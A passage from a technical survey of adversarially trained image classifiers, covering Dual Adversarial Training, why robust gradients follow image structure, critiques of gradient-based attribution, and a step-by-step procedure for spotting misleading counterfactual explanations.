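
DAT learns which images can occur (the support of the data), but in theory it does not learn how often each occurs. Suppose the attack produces images distributed exactly like real ones. Any such image is then equally likely to be real or fake, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 0.5. This corresponds to an energy of 0, whether the image is of a common or a rare kind. Images outside the support get an energy of 0 or more.

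Once the samples match the data, JEM's loss can stop changing the network at any energy level, so common images can have lower energy than rare ones. DAT's loss stops changing the network only when the energy is 0 throughout the support of the data. For example, if the correct class probabilities for an ambiguous image are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the ideal DAT logits are their logarithms, −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, whose exponentials add up to 1 and therefore give an energy of 0.

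The proof assumes a perfect attack, unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. In practice the attack takes a limited number of steps, but *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* still reports varied images. JEM is also partly affected, because its short sampling runs do not recover the true density. Because of the step limit, low energy in a counterfactual can at best indicate a possible cat, not necessarily a typical one.

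### Image quality and accuracy

The table gives accuracy, robust accuracy and the FID of generated images. Robust accuracy is measured at an l2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| | AT | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| | RATIO | 92.2 | 76.3 | 22.0 |
| | DAT, 40 steps | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
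| | DAT, 50 steps | 90.7 | 74.7 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 72.2 | 47.8 | 23.6 |
| | RATIO | 71.6 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| | DAT, 45 steps | 65.8 | 45.9 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AT | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
| | DAT, 15 steps | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| | DAT, 30 steps | 56.0 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | AT | 78.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| | DAT, 110 steps | 75.8 | 56.4 | 3.3 |

The better images come with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with a loss of more than six points on CIFAR-100. Using more attack steps during training improves the images further but lowers accuracy. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from milder augmentation (random alteration) of the images used in the generative loss. With the same strong augmentation for both losses, DAT's FID is 15.4, which is still much better than RATIO's.

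The ConvNeXt-L rows exaggerate the improvement. The AT network had trained on l-infinity perturbations and DAT switched it to l2, which explains the jump in l2 robustness. A DAT version that kept l-infinity perturbations had an l2 robust accuracy of 33.4%, the same as the AT network's. The AT network's FID of 44.5 was measured on unaltered outliers, because Yin, Zhang and colleagues chose the number of generation steps that gave each network its best FID, and for this network that number was zero. DAT's FID of 3.29 is comparable to that of some dedicated image generators, such as the diffusion model LDM-4-G (3.60), although the best in the paper's comparison reaches 1.73.

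DAT loses RATIO's main advantage, which is better separation of inliers from perturbed outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and perturbed house numbers as outliers, the worst-case AUC was 91.3% for RATIO, 83.3% for DAT and 83.1% for AT. With perturbed CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, it was 75.2%, 64.8% and 63.6%, respectively. Training on outliers therefore lowers a classifier's confidence on them only if the loss penalizes high confidence.

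*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced EB-JDAT, another joint model, which is trained without outliers. It keeps SGLD and adds a search around each inlier for nearby images of high energy, then trains the model to bring their energy closer to the inlier's. On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT reached an accuracy of 90.4%, an FID of 27.4 and a robust accuracy of about 66% against l-infinity attacks of 8/255. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results table lists that figure under a weaker attack.) The FID is three times DAT's, but the robust accuracies are not comparable because DAT's was measured against l2 attacks. Jiang and colleagues tested larger images only on 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, describe training on complex images as still difficult, and did not produce counterfactuals.

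### The counterfactual comparison

Yin, Zhang and colleagues tested counterfactuals by running targeted attacks on training images with budgets up to 10. They compared DAT with RATIO and an ordinary classifier on average confidence in the target class and on class-wise FID. Class-wise FID compares the counterfactuals for each target class with real images of that class only, then averages over the classes. Unlike standard FID, it does not reward leaving an image unchanged, because an unchanged photograph of a dog scores badly as a cat.

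| Network | Budget | Confidence in target | Class-wise FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATIO | 8 | 0.89 | 43.18 |
| DAT | 4 | about the same | 25.53 |

DAT needed half the budget and produced images much closer to the target class. Both are good results, since a counterfactual should also stay near the original. But comparing the networks at equal confidence is questionable, because RATIO is underconfident without temperature rescaling. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 19.4%, compared with 1.7% for DAT. With the temperature of 0.41 that Augustin and colleagues fitted to RATIO-0.5, a confidence of 0.89 becomes more than 0.99. RATIO would therefore have reached a calibrated confidence of 0.89 at a smaller budget, where its FID could be better or worse.

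The comparison also omits plain AT, although every DAT network starts as a plain AT network. It therefore cannot show how much of the improvement over RATIO comes from the generative loss, though the contribution is likely large given the scores for generated images.

DAT is overconfident on larger datasets. Its calibration error was 18.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.5% for RATIO. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 9.2% for AT, 15.0% for DAT with 15 steps, and 24.6% for DAT with 30 steps. The networks that produce more realistic images thus give less reliable confidences, which makes it harder to judge how much of a visible change was needed for the decision.

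### Realism and explanation

Realistic counterfactuals are easier to interpret because viewers do not have to guess whether a patch of colour is an ear or an artefact. DAT also uses the same network to classify and change the image, so no separate generator can add details that the classifier ignores. Yin, Zhang and colleagues call this "self-explanation".

An explanation has to show what the classifier relies on, which FID does not measure. DAT and RATIO are different classifiers, so their counterfactuals explain different decisions. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, its counterfactual should add water, and would score well if that water looked realistic. An accurate counterfactual may look ugly, however, if the network relies on a crude texture.

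The energy introduces a further complication. DAT produces a counterfactual by raising the target's logit, which is the sum of two parts:

$$f_t(x) = \ln \hat p_t(x) - E(x)$$

The first part is the log-confidence, which determines the decision. The second rises when the image becomes more plausible, whatever its class. If a change to the background raises three logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2, the target's logit rises by 2 while its confidence stays at 0.67. Viewers may then think the new background contributed to the decision, when it only made the image more realistic. However, a search for confidence alone can succeed by raising the energy, which makes the image less plausible.

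The budget series in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* give some information about individual decisions. One starts from an ImageNet photograph of a ladybug, to which the network gave a confidence of 0.01 for "ladybug" and 0.26 for "daisy". At a budget of 10, a search towards "daisy" raised its confidence to 0.69, while a search towards "ladybug" reached only 0.03 and needed a budget of 30 to reach 0.67. The photograph was evidently much closer to being classified as a daisy than as a ladybug. The series don't show whether the features added along the way are the ones the network used on the original photograph. Testing that would require altering those features independently and measuring the effect on the network's output.

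## Why robust gradients follow image structure

Adversarial training (AT) penalises sensitivity to small changes in every direction, whether or not the changes are realistic. Yet changing an image along the gradients of the resulting networks produces recognisable features such as ears and stripes. The most developed explanation is that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes that never occur among real images, so the sensitivity that remains follows the structure of real images.

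### Directions along and away from the data

Almost every point in pixel space looks like static. Photographs fill only a thin part of the space, and only certain small changes to a photograph, such as warming the light or turning a dog's head slightly, produce another plausible one. The data manifold is an idealised curved surface that contains the real images and has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Close to any image, the surface is nearly flat, so every small change splits into an on-manifold part along the surface and an off-manifold part at right angles to it.

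Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, estimated these directions for CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. Their autoencoder compressed each image to 128 numbers, which gives 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072. A gradient pointing in a random direction would therefore have about 4% of its squared length along these 128 directions.

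They defined two ratios for a classifier output $f$ at an image $x$:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]},\qquad \rho_2=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}$$

Here $u$ is random noise of equal strength in every direction, $u_{\text{off}}$ is its off-manifold part, and $P$ keeps only the on-manifold part of a vector. A low $\rho_1$ means off-manifold noise accounts for little of the change in the output, and a low $\rho_2$ means the gradient lies almost entirely along the data manifold. The theorem is that the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero.

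Suppose images have only two pixel values, $x$ and $y$, all real images lie on the line $y=0$, and $f=3x+y$. The gradient is (3, 1), with a squared length of 10. Its off-manifold part is (0, 1), with a squared length of 1, so $\rho_2=0.1$. Noise $(u_x, u_y)$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each value changes the output by $3u_x+u_y$, whose average square is $9\sigma^2+\sigma^2=10\sigma^2$. The off-manifold part alone changes it by $u_y$, whose average square is $\sigma^2$, so $\rho_1$ is also 0.1. The ratios agree for noise of any size because this function is linear. A network is nonlinear, so its ratios agree only when the noise is small.

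The theorem makes "the gradient follows image structure" measurable, but it does not explain why robust training should lower either ratio. Srinivas and colleagues give an argument for that, which the same example illustrates. Let $f=ax+by$, and add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, $a^2+b^2$, to the training loss. Every training image has $y=0$, so $b$ has no effect on how well the function fits the data, and training brings it to zero to lower the penalty. Reducing $a$ also lowers the penalty but makes the fit worse, so training reaches a value of $a$ that balances the two. Without the penalty, the loss does not depend on $b$, so $b$ keeps its random starting value.

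The squared gradient of a deep network also splits into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and only penalising the on-manifold part conflicts with accuracy. AT does not penalise the gradient's length directly, but it also limits how much the output can change near each image. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues rely on experiments rather than a proof.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still be useless as an explanation. For example, replacing the grass behind a dog with sand is realistic but does not make the dog more like a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the pixels of each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. If people photograph cats and dogs against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

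They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one, which knows exactly how the images of each class are distributed. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-confidence is

$$\nabla \log p(y\,|\,x)=\nabla\log p(x\,|\,y)-\sum_j p(j\,|\,x)\,\nabla\log p(x\,|\,j)$$

Images of every class have the same distribution in the background pixels (the distractor), so each term $\nabla\log p(x\,|\,j)$ has the same value $d$ there. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the average of these terms weighted by those probabilities is also $d$, and the optimal classifier's gradient there is $d-d=0$. The gradient therefore lies entirely on the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look aligned to people exactly when they have this property.

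This definition of signal is purely statistical. If most ships in a dataset are on water, the water is informative about the class, so it counts as signal and the optimal classifier has a gradient there too. With many varied classes, almost every background is informative about some class, so there may be no distractor. The theory then predicts only that the gradient lies along the data, not that it picks out the object.

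### Measuring the alignment

Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including randomized smoothing, a penalty on gradient length and AT, each at increasing strength. They added random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal size to the images and measured how much the output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

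To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient with the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, supplies an estimate of it. They rated the resemblance with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in an older classifier and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Resemblance rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The results fall into three regimes:

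| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Much reduced | Poorly aligned |

Boreiko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 counterfactuals, which looked best at intermediate training radii. But they judged images made in many steps, while Srinivas and colleagues measured single gradients.

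The score is an imperfect reference for robust gradients because it includes changes that make the background more probable, while the theory predicts that the optimal classifier's gradient is zero in an uninformative background. Resemblance to the score therefore supports the claim that robust gradients lie along the data, but not the claim that they single out the signal. To test the second claim in a smaller experiment, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit, where it carried no information, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

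The manifold account also needs enough images to outline a surface. For sparse data, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that, under a limit on the size of the gradients and offsets, the classifier that best fits the data has gradients parallel to the training image itself and the greatest possible local robustness. In their experiments, larger networks came closer to this solution, and networks moved away from it when data augmentation supplied more varied images.

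A gradient that is a scaled copy of the photograph would look perfectly aligned. But for a photograph of a dog, the gradient for "cat" would also be a scaled copy of the dog photograph, so following it a short distance would only make the picture brighter or darker.

### What outlier training should add

Srinivas and colleagues did not train on outliers, so the following is an inference from their theory. RATIO's outlier term trains the classifier to give uniform confidence throughout the neighbourhood of each outlier. Changing the colour or texture of a chair in a photograph can produce another realistic image, but it carries no information about whether an image shows a cat or a truck, so it is a distractor change for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Inliers contain only the distractors that accompany the ten classes, while a varied set of outliers contains many more. The outlier term should therefore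 reduce sensitivity to distractors that are absent from AT, and this effect should be largest far from the inliers.

If so, AT and RATIO networks of similar robustness should produce similar counterfactuals from inliers but behave differently around outliers. Augustin and colleagues found roughly this on CIFAR-10, where the AT network became confident near outliers before class features appeared. The theory could also explain why ACET yields recognisable class features even though it never trains on perturbed inliers. These findings predate the theory, though, and could have other explanations, such as the larger number of training images.

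The inference also has a gap, because a loss that flattens the output shortens the gradient but does not necessarily align its direction with class features. A network could be almost flat around an outlier and still have a small gradient that looks like noise. Too large an outlier radius could also suppress sensitivity to real class features, much as excessive robustness does on inliers. A direct test would measure the sensitivity of AT and RATIO networks with the same inlier radius to each kind of change at inliers, at outliers and along the path of a counterfactual search.

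### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness and alignment are two descriptions of one property, training for alignment should produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this with a loss that contains no perturbed images:

$$L(e_y,\hat p(x))+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Moving image $x$ in the target direction $g(x,t)$ should make it look more like class $t$, and the cosine is 1 when the gradient points in that direction. A gradient of (3, 1) with a target of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.95 and adds 0.05 to the sum. A gradient of (300, 100) adds the same amount, because the cosine does not depend on length. This matters for the test because penalising gradient length was already known to improve robustness.

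Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest substitute points from the training image towards a representative of the target class, which can be an arbitrary image of that class, the average of all its images, or its image closest to the training image. A more principled substitute is a direction computed with a diffusion model. They ran large-budget targeted attacks on the trained networks to see whether class features appeared, and then measured robust accuracy.

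In some settings the resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. The method did better than adversarial training when there was little training data, and also for vision transformers trained from scratch. Adding the alignment term to existing robust training methods improved robustness by up to 2.24% against the attacks used in training and up to 5.25% against other attacks.

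The geometry suggests why direction alone could have this effect. Suppose a gradient has an on-manifold part of length 3 and an off-manifold part of length 9, for a total length of about 9.5. If classification fixes the on-manifold part, aligning the gradient means removing the off-manifold part, which leaves a length of 3. A small perturbation can then change the output only about a third as much. But the targets from the diffusion model complicate the interpretation, because they also transfer what that model has learned about images.

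Alignment and AT are still not interchangeable. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier's gradient to correct an image generator's intermediate images. The classifier learned to distinguish these intermediate images from ones obtained by running the generator backwards from real photographs. Its training combined AT with an alignment term that rewards gradients pointing from a slightly noised image back to the original. Without AT the gradients were unstable, and without the alignment term they were so small that extra correction steps did not help. One correction with the classifier trained using both improved the generator's FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.57.

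### Robust and non-robust features

The manifold account attributes adversarial vulnerability to sensitivity that the training data leave unconstrained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that networks learn this sensitivity because it improves their accuracy. On this view, images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot perceive, and ordinary networks use them.

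A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still correlates with that class after the worst permitted perturbation. In the toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features are useful but not robust, while the strong feature is both. After adversarial training, the classifier's gradient is nonzero only for the strong feature.

This is a problem for the idea that Bayes-optimal gradients are perceptually aligned. The optimal classifier uses everything that predicts the label, including the 10,000 weak features, so much of its gradient would consist of changes too faint to see. These features are signal by the statistical definition, so if photographs contain many such features, a network must give up some signal to become perceptually aligned, and it should lose accuracy as a result.

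The manifold account, by contrast, predicts little loss of accuracy until robustness becomes excessive. But even AT with a small radius lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. This suggests that mild robust training already discards something useful, though robust training is also harder, which may explain some of the drop. The two accounts are compatible if AT removes both sensitivity that the data never constrained and sensitivity to faint predictive patterns. Removing either makes the gradient easier to recognise, so we can't tell from its appearance how much each process contributed.

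### Adding the same function to every logit

A more basic objection is that a gradient may have nothing to do with the classifier's decisions. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider adding the same arbitrary function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit. The differences between logits do not change, so all confidences and predictions stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. Two networks can therefore classify every image identically even if one has logit gradients that look like a dog and the other has logit gradients that look like static.

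*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps of the image regions behind a classification. Making all the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer changed the heatmaps computed from logits but not those computed from softmax outputs.

The gradient that Augustin and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues follow is that of the log-confidence, and there the added function cancels:

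$$\big(\nabla f_t+\nabla g\big)-\sum_j \hat p_j\big(\nabla f_j+\nabla g\big)=\nabla f_t-\sum_j \hat p_j\nabla f_j$$

Suppose two classes have confidences of 0.5 each and logit gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 0). The log-confidence gradient of the first class is (2, 0) − (1, 0) = (1, 0). Adding a function with gradient (0, 50) to both logits changes their gradients to (2, 50) and (0, 50), which are dominated by a direction that has no bearing on the decision. The log-confidence gradient is still (2, 50) − (1, 50) = (1, 0). The objection therefore does not apply to counterfactuals that maximise confidence, but it does apply to those made with Dual Adversarial Training, because that method increases the target's logit, which includes the energy.

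The objection also affects the evidence for alignment. Srinivas and colleagues computed their resemblance scores from gradients taken before the softmax. Their main CIFAR-10 results use the sum of all ten logits, so a function added to every logit is counted ten times. The scores therefore partly reflect the common level of the logits, which doesn't affect classification.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look structured because the logits act as an implicit model of how probable an image is. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training networks to improve or worsen that implicit model. They then generated images by climbing a logit and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class:

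| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Improved image model | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Worsened image model | 74.9 | 16.4 |

The network with the worsened image model had the noisiest gradients but classified more accurately than the one with the improved image model, so clean logit gradients are not a sign of better classification.

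Even confidence gradients can be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For a single pixel value $x$, the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 10. This problem affects a completed counterfactual less than a single gradient. A ripple may send the search in a poor direction, but the network still assigns the reported confidence to the final image.

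### Whether gradients mark the features used

Many explanation methods assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the classification. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption by ranking the pixels of each image by gradient size. They then trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked pixels. If the assumption holds, the network trained on top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

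Across four image datasets, gradients from adversarially trained networks passed this test fairly consistently. Gradients from ordinary networks often failed it, although a simple network's gradients passed on house numbers. Shah and colleagues report that the results also hold for gradients of the loss, which do not change when the same function is added to every logit.

The test trains new networks, so it shows which pixels contain information about the class, not necessarily which ones the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. Adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit, while ordinary networks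 had them on both blocks.

They call this failure feature leakage. The block that is uninformative in one image contains the digit in other images of the dataset, and the gradient highlights both places where a digit could be. For a simplified version of the dataset, they proved that leakage occurs in ordinary networks with one very wide hidden layer.

These results concern only where a gradient is large, not what a search that follows it would draw there.

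### The distance from human categories

All of this evidence comes from real images and their surroundings. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked what else a network confidently accepts as a member of a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient of the log-confidence until the confidence in the class exceeded 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then measured how widely the resulting images spread through pixel space, using the participation ratio:

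$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along independent directions. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction.

The ratio was about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network accepted. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still around 250 for the most robust ones. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. They also argue that the gap explains adversarial examples, since a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image.

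Most of the accepted images looked like noise, even for robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, while one with 71% produced a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from its classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a ratio of more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Images from the more robust ImageNet networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

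These numbers probably make the network's categories look further from human ones than they are. Pure noise has a ratio close to 3,072, and an ordinary network becomes confident after such a small change that most of the spread in the accepted images comes from the starting noise. The comparison set is also narrow, because people recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures as well as in clean photographs. Adding a little independent noise to every pixel of a photograph creates variation in all 3,072 directions without hiding the cat. The unrecognisable images are stronger evidence of a difference from human categories, because even a network with 43% robust accuracy, which resists many small attacks on real photographs, confidently accepts noise as every class.

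Outlier training should help most with searches that start from noise, because RATIO penalises high confidence on images that belong to no class. Salvatore and colleagues don't report whether any of their 18 networks were trained with such a penalty, so we can't tell from their results how much it would shrink these regions.

### Learned features and visible changes

When a search that increases the log-confidence in "cat" turns a photograph of a dog into a recognisable cat, the network's confidence responds to visible cat features along that path. This is good evidence that the network's decisions near that photograph do not depend mainly on imperceptible patterns. It is not evidence that the network has learned what a cat is, because the same network may also classify static as a cat when the search starts from noise.

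A recognisable feature may also lie outside the object, like the water around a ship. A gradient shows only how small changes to the image would affect the output. If a dog's ears already contribute all they can to the confidence in "dog", the gradient at those pixels is close to zero, even though removing the ears might change the decision.

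## Recognising a counterfactual that misleads

Some counterfactuals show no recognisable feature of the target class. The search may have missed a better image within the perturbation budget, the budget may have been wrong for the target, or the classifier may respond to something people do not see. All three causes can produce similar images, but only the last is a finding about the classifier.

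The final confidence helps to tell these causes apart. Suppose a search for "cat" ends with a picture that contains no visible cat. If the network's confidence in "cat" is 0.98, the search succeeded, and the network will give that picture 0.98 regardless of how it was found. If the confidence is 0.20, the picture is only the best that one search could find within one budget. More search steps or a larger budget might produce an obvious cat from the same network.

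Boreiko and colleagues give three reasons for meaningless counterfactuals: too small a budget for changing the image, a classifier that has not learned the right features, and spurious features. They attribute all three to imperfect classifiers, which seems wrong for the budget, because even a perfect classifier should have low confidence in "tennis ball" for a slightly altered soccer ball.

A network's high confidence in a meaningless picture does not show that the same pattern affects its decisions on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues add that classifiers learn to tell classes from each other, not from pictures that show nothing recognisable. An unrecognisable image is therefore a less direct test of how a network distinguishes cats from dogs.

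### High confidence without visible features

Augustin and colleagues collect RATIO's failures in an appendix and stress that every model they tested had the same problems. The most serious is a confidence near 1.0 with almost no visible feature of the class. In one CIFAR-10 example that started from an outlier, RATIO's confidence was too high before the search had changed anything. In another, it started low, as it should, but rose to 1.0 without any interpretable feature appearing. On CIFAR-100, starting from a painting, RATIO-0.5 and AT-0.5 both reached a confidence of 1.0 for "squirrel" with almost no squirrel visible in the image.

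A likely reason is that training covers only part of the space the search explores. RATIO lowers confidence within a distance of 1.0 of its training outliers, while these searches go up to 3. One can check for this by recording the classifier's confidence on the unaltered image, then comparing the budget at which confidence rises with the budget at which a feature becomes visible.

Cars and trucks on CIFAR-10 are a less clear case, because confidence can flip from 0 to 1 while a viewer can hardly tell what changed. The classifier may be using a pattern that people miss, or a 32 × 32 photograph of a car may need only a small change to become a plausible truck. Showing the picture to people who do not know the target class would help to decide between these explanations. If they answer "truck", the change was subtle but real, whereas if they still answer "car", the classifier responded to something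 else.

### Distorted people and overlaid objects

On CIFAR-100, most of the failures were in the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". The search distorted faces and bodies without making the target class clearer. Augustin and colleagues point out that human anatomy is complex and that viewers easily notice errors in it. They also suspect that the training outliers contribute, because 80 Million Tiny Images contains many photographs of people, which cause the same conflict as the dogs and trucks left in the dataset do for CIFAR-10.

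The paper does not test this explanation. One could test it by removing people from the outlier set, retraining, and repeating the searches. A quicker check is to run the searches on an AT network with the same inlier radius. If that network distorts people just as badly, the outliers cannot be the main cause, since AT does not use any.

At ImageNet resolution, the new object often looks like a transparent layer over the old scene, or appears several times, for example as separate dog heads. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the l2 budget, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Objects in unusual positions also led to several overlapping copies. Repeating the search with a norm that concentrates the change shows how much of the problem comes from the l2 budget.

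Changing the norm does not always help. When Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a flagpole into a crutch with an l1.5 budget, the search produced a faint crutch on top of the flagpole. The rest of the scene, a lighthouse and the sea, had no sensible place for a crutch. Another photograph or a closer target class would have been a fairer test. Still, if the network assigns near-certain confidence to a faint overlay, that is a finding about the network, even when the overlay's appearance is partly due to the budget. Augustin and colleagues found that all their Restricted ImageNet models assigned extremely high confidence to such overlays.

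### Wrong labels and unreachable targets

Many of the failures on house numbers began with a wrong label. At least four of the first eight images in Augustin and colleagues' random selection are obviously mislabelled. The remedy is to check the original image and correct any wrong label before searching for a counterfactual.

High-contrast digits cause a different problem because the budget can be too small to erase them. Turning a white stroke of 100 pixels black changes 300 values by 1 each, an l2 distance of √300, or about 17.3, while the largest budget in these experiments was 3. This budget was also too small to turn some outliers into a proper digit. Only ACET and RATIO kept their confidence low on these, which is correct even though the picture looks like a failure. On a few test images, however, confidence rose at small budgets without any digit appearing, and the limited budget does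 not explain that failure.

Distant ImageNet classes are often out of reach for the same reason. The change from a paddle to a bearskin hat, among the worst-rated in Boreiko and colleagues' user study, could not be made within the budget. A partial change can still be informative. An image of a compass remained a compass when changed towards a digital watch, but it gained well-placed digits.

Raising the perturbation budget is the obvious way to check a counterfactual, but once the changes replace most of the photograph, we can learn little from the picture about the classifier's decision on the original. In an l2 series towards "geyser", the pictures either showed no meaningful change or ended up far from the original.

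### A checking procedure

Confidences need temperature rescaling before they can be judged high or low. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

With the label checked and the confidences rescaled, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Plot confidence against budget.** Mark where the first feature of the target class becomes visible, and record how far the image actually moved, since a search can stop well inside its budget. It also helps to plot the closest rival class.
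2. **Repeat the search from several starts.** Large differences in final confidence mean that some searches failed. Similar results make a failure less likely but cannot rule it out.
3. **Run an ordinary network as a control.** It should reach high confidence at a tiny budget and show only noise. If it does not, the search itself is probably faulty, because ordinary networks are easy to fool.
4. **Start from outliers as well.** A photograph of a dog already has eyes, fur and four legs, so a cat made from it owes much to the original. A cat made from a photograph of a chair has to come almost entirely from the classifier.
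5. **Inspect random samples.** Choose the images before seeing any results, and show the failures along with the successes.

An image from another network can also test the search. If a second network produces a clear cat within the same budget, and the first network gives that image a higher confidence than its own result, the first network's search missed a better image.

A small random sample can also miss a failure. If a failure affects 5% of images, a random sample of 20 will include no examples of it 36% of the time, and a sample of 48 will include none 9% of the time. Augustin and colleagues showed 48 random counterfactuals for each of their low-resolution datasets but only 20 for Restricted ImageNet.

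The values in the following table are invented to show how to read the results. They are rescaled confidences in "cat" for searches that start from different CIFAR-10 photographs, at increasing l2 budgets.

| Invented case | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Pointed ears from 1.5 |
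| Unseen pattern | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No cat features |
| Budget too small | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Faint ears at 3 |
| Failed search | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.19 | Coloured blotches |
| Ordinary network (control) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fine noise |

When the counterfactual is informative, the classifier's confidence rises as the ears appear. In the failed search, confidence drops from 0.31 to 0.12 when the budget grows from 1 to 1.5, even though the larger budget still allows the image found at 1. If restarting the search four times at a budget of 3 produced clear ears and a confidence of 0.95, the blotches would not be evidence of which features the classifier requires.

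To confirm that the budget was too small, rerun the search from new starting points with the same budget, and then with a larger one. If new starts with a budget of 3 all end with a confidence between 0.20 and 0.23, while a budget of 6 gives 0.95 and an obvious cat, the original budget was the problem. Neither check can rule out the problem of the unseen pattern. New starts may also produce a convincing cat, but the network still gives a confidence of 0.90 to a picture that has hardly changed.

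A real series shows why the rival class is worth plotting. It comes from Yin and colleagues, who used an ImageNet network trained with DAT, the generative method described earlier. Their photograph had a confidence of 0.02 for "chimpanzee" and 0.03 for "gorilla". The search was for "chimpanzee":

| Budget | Chimpanzee | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
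| 50 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

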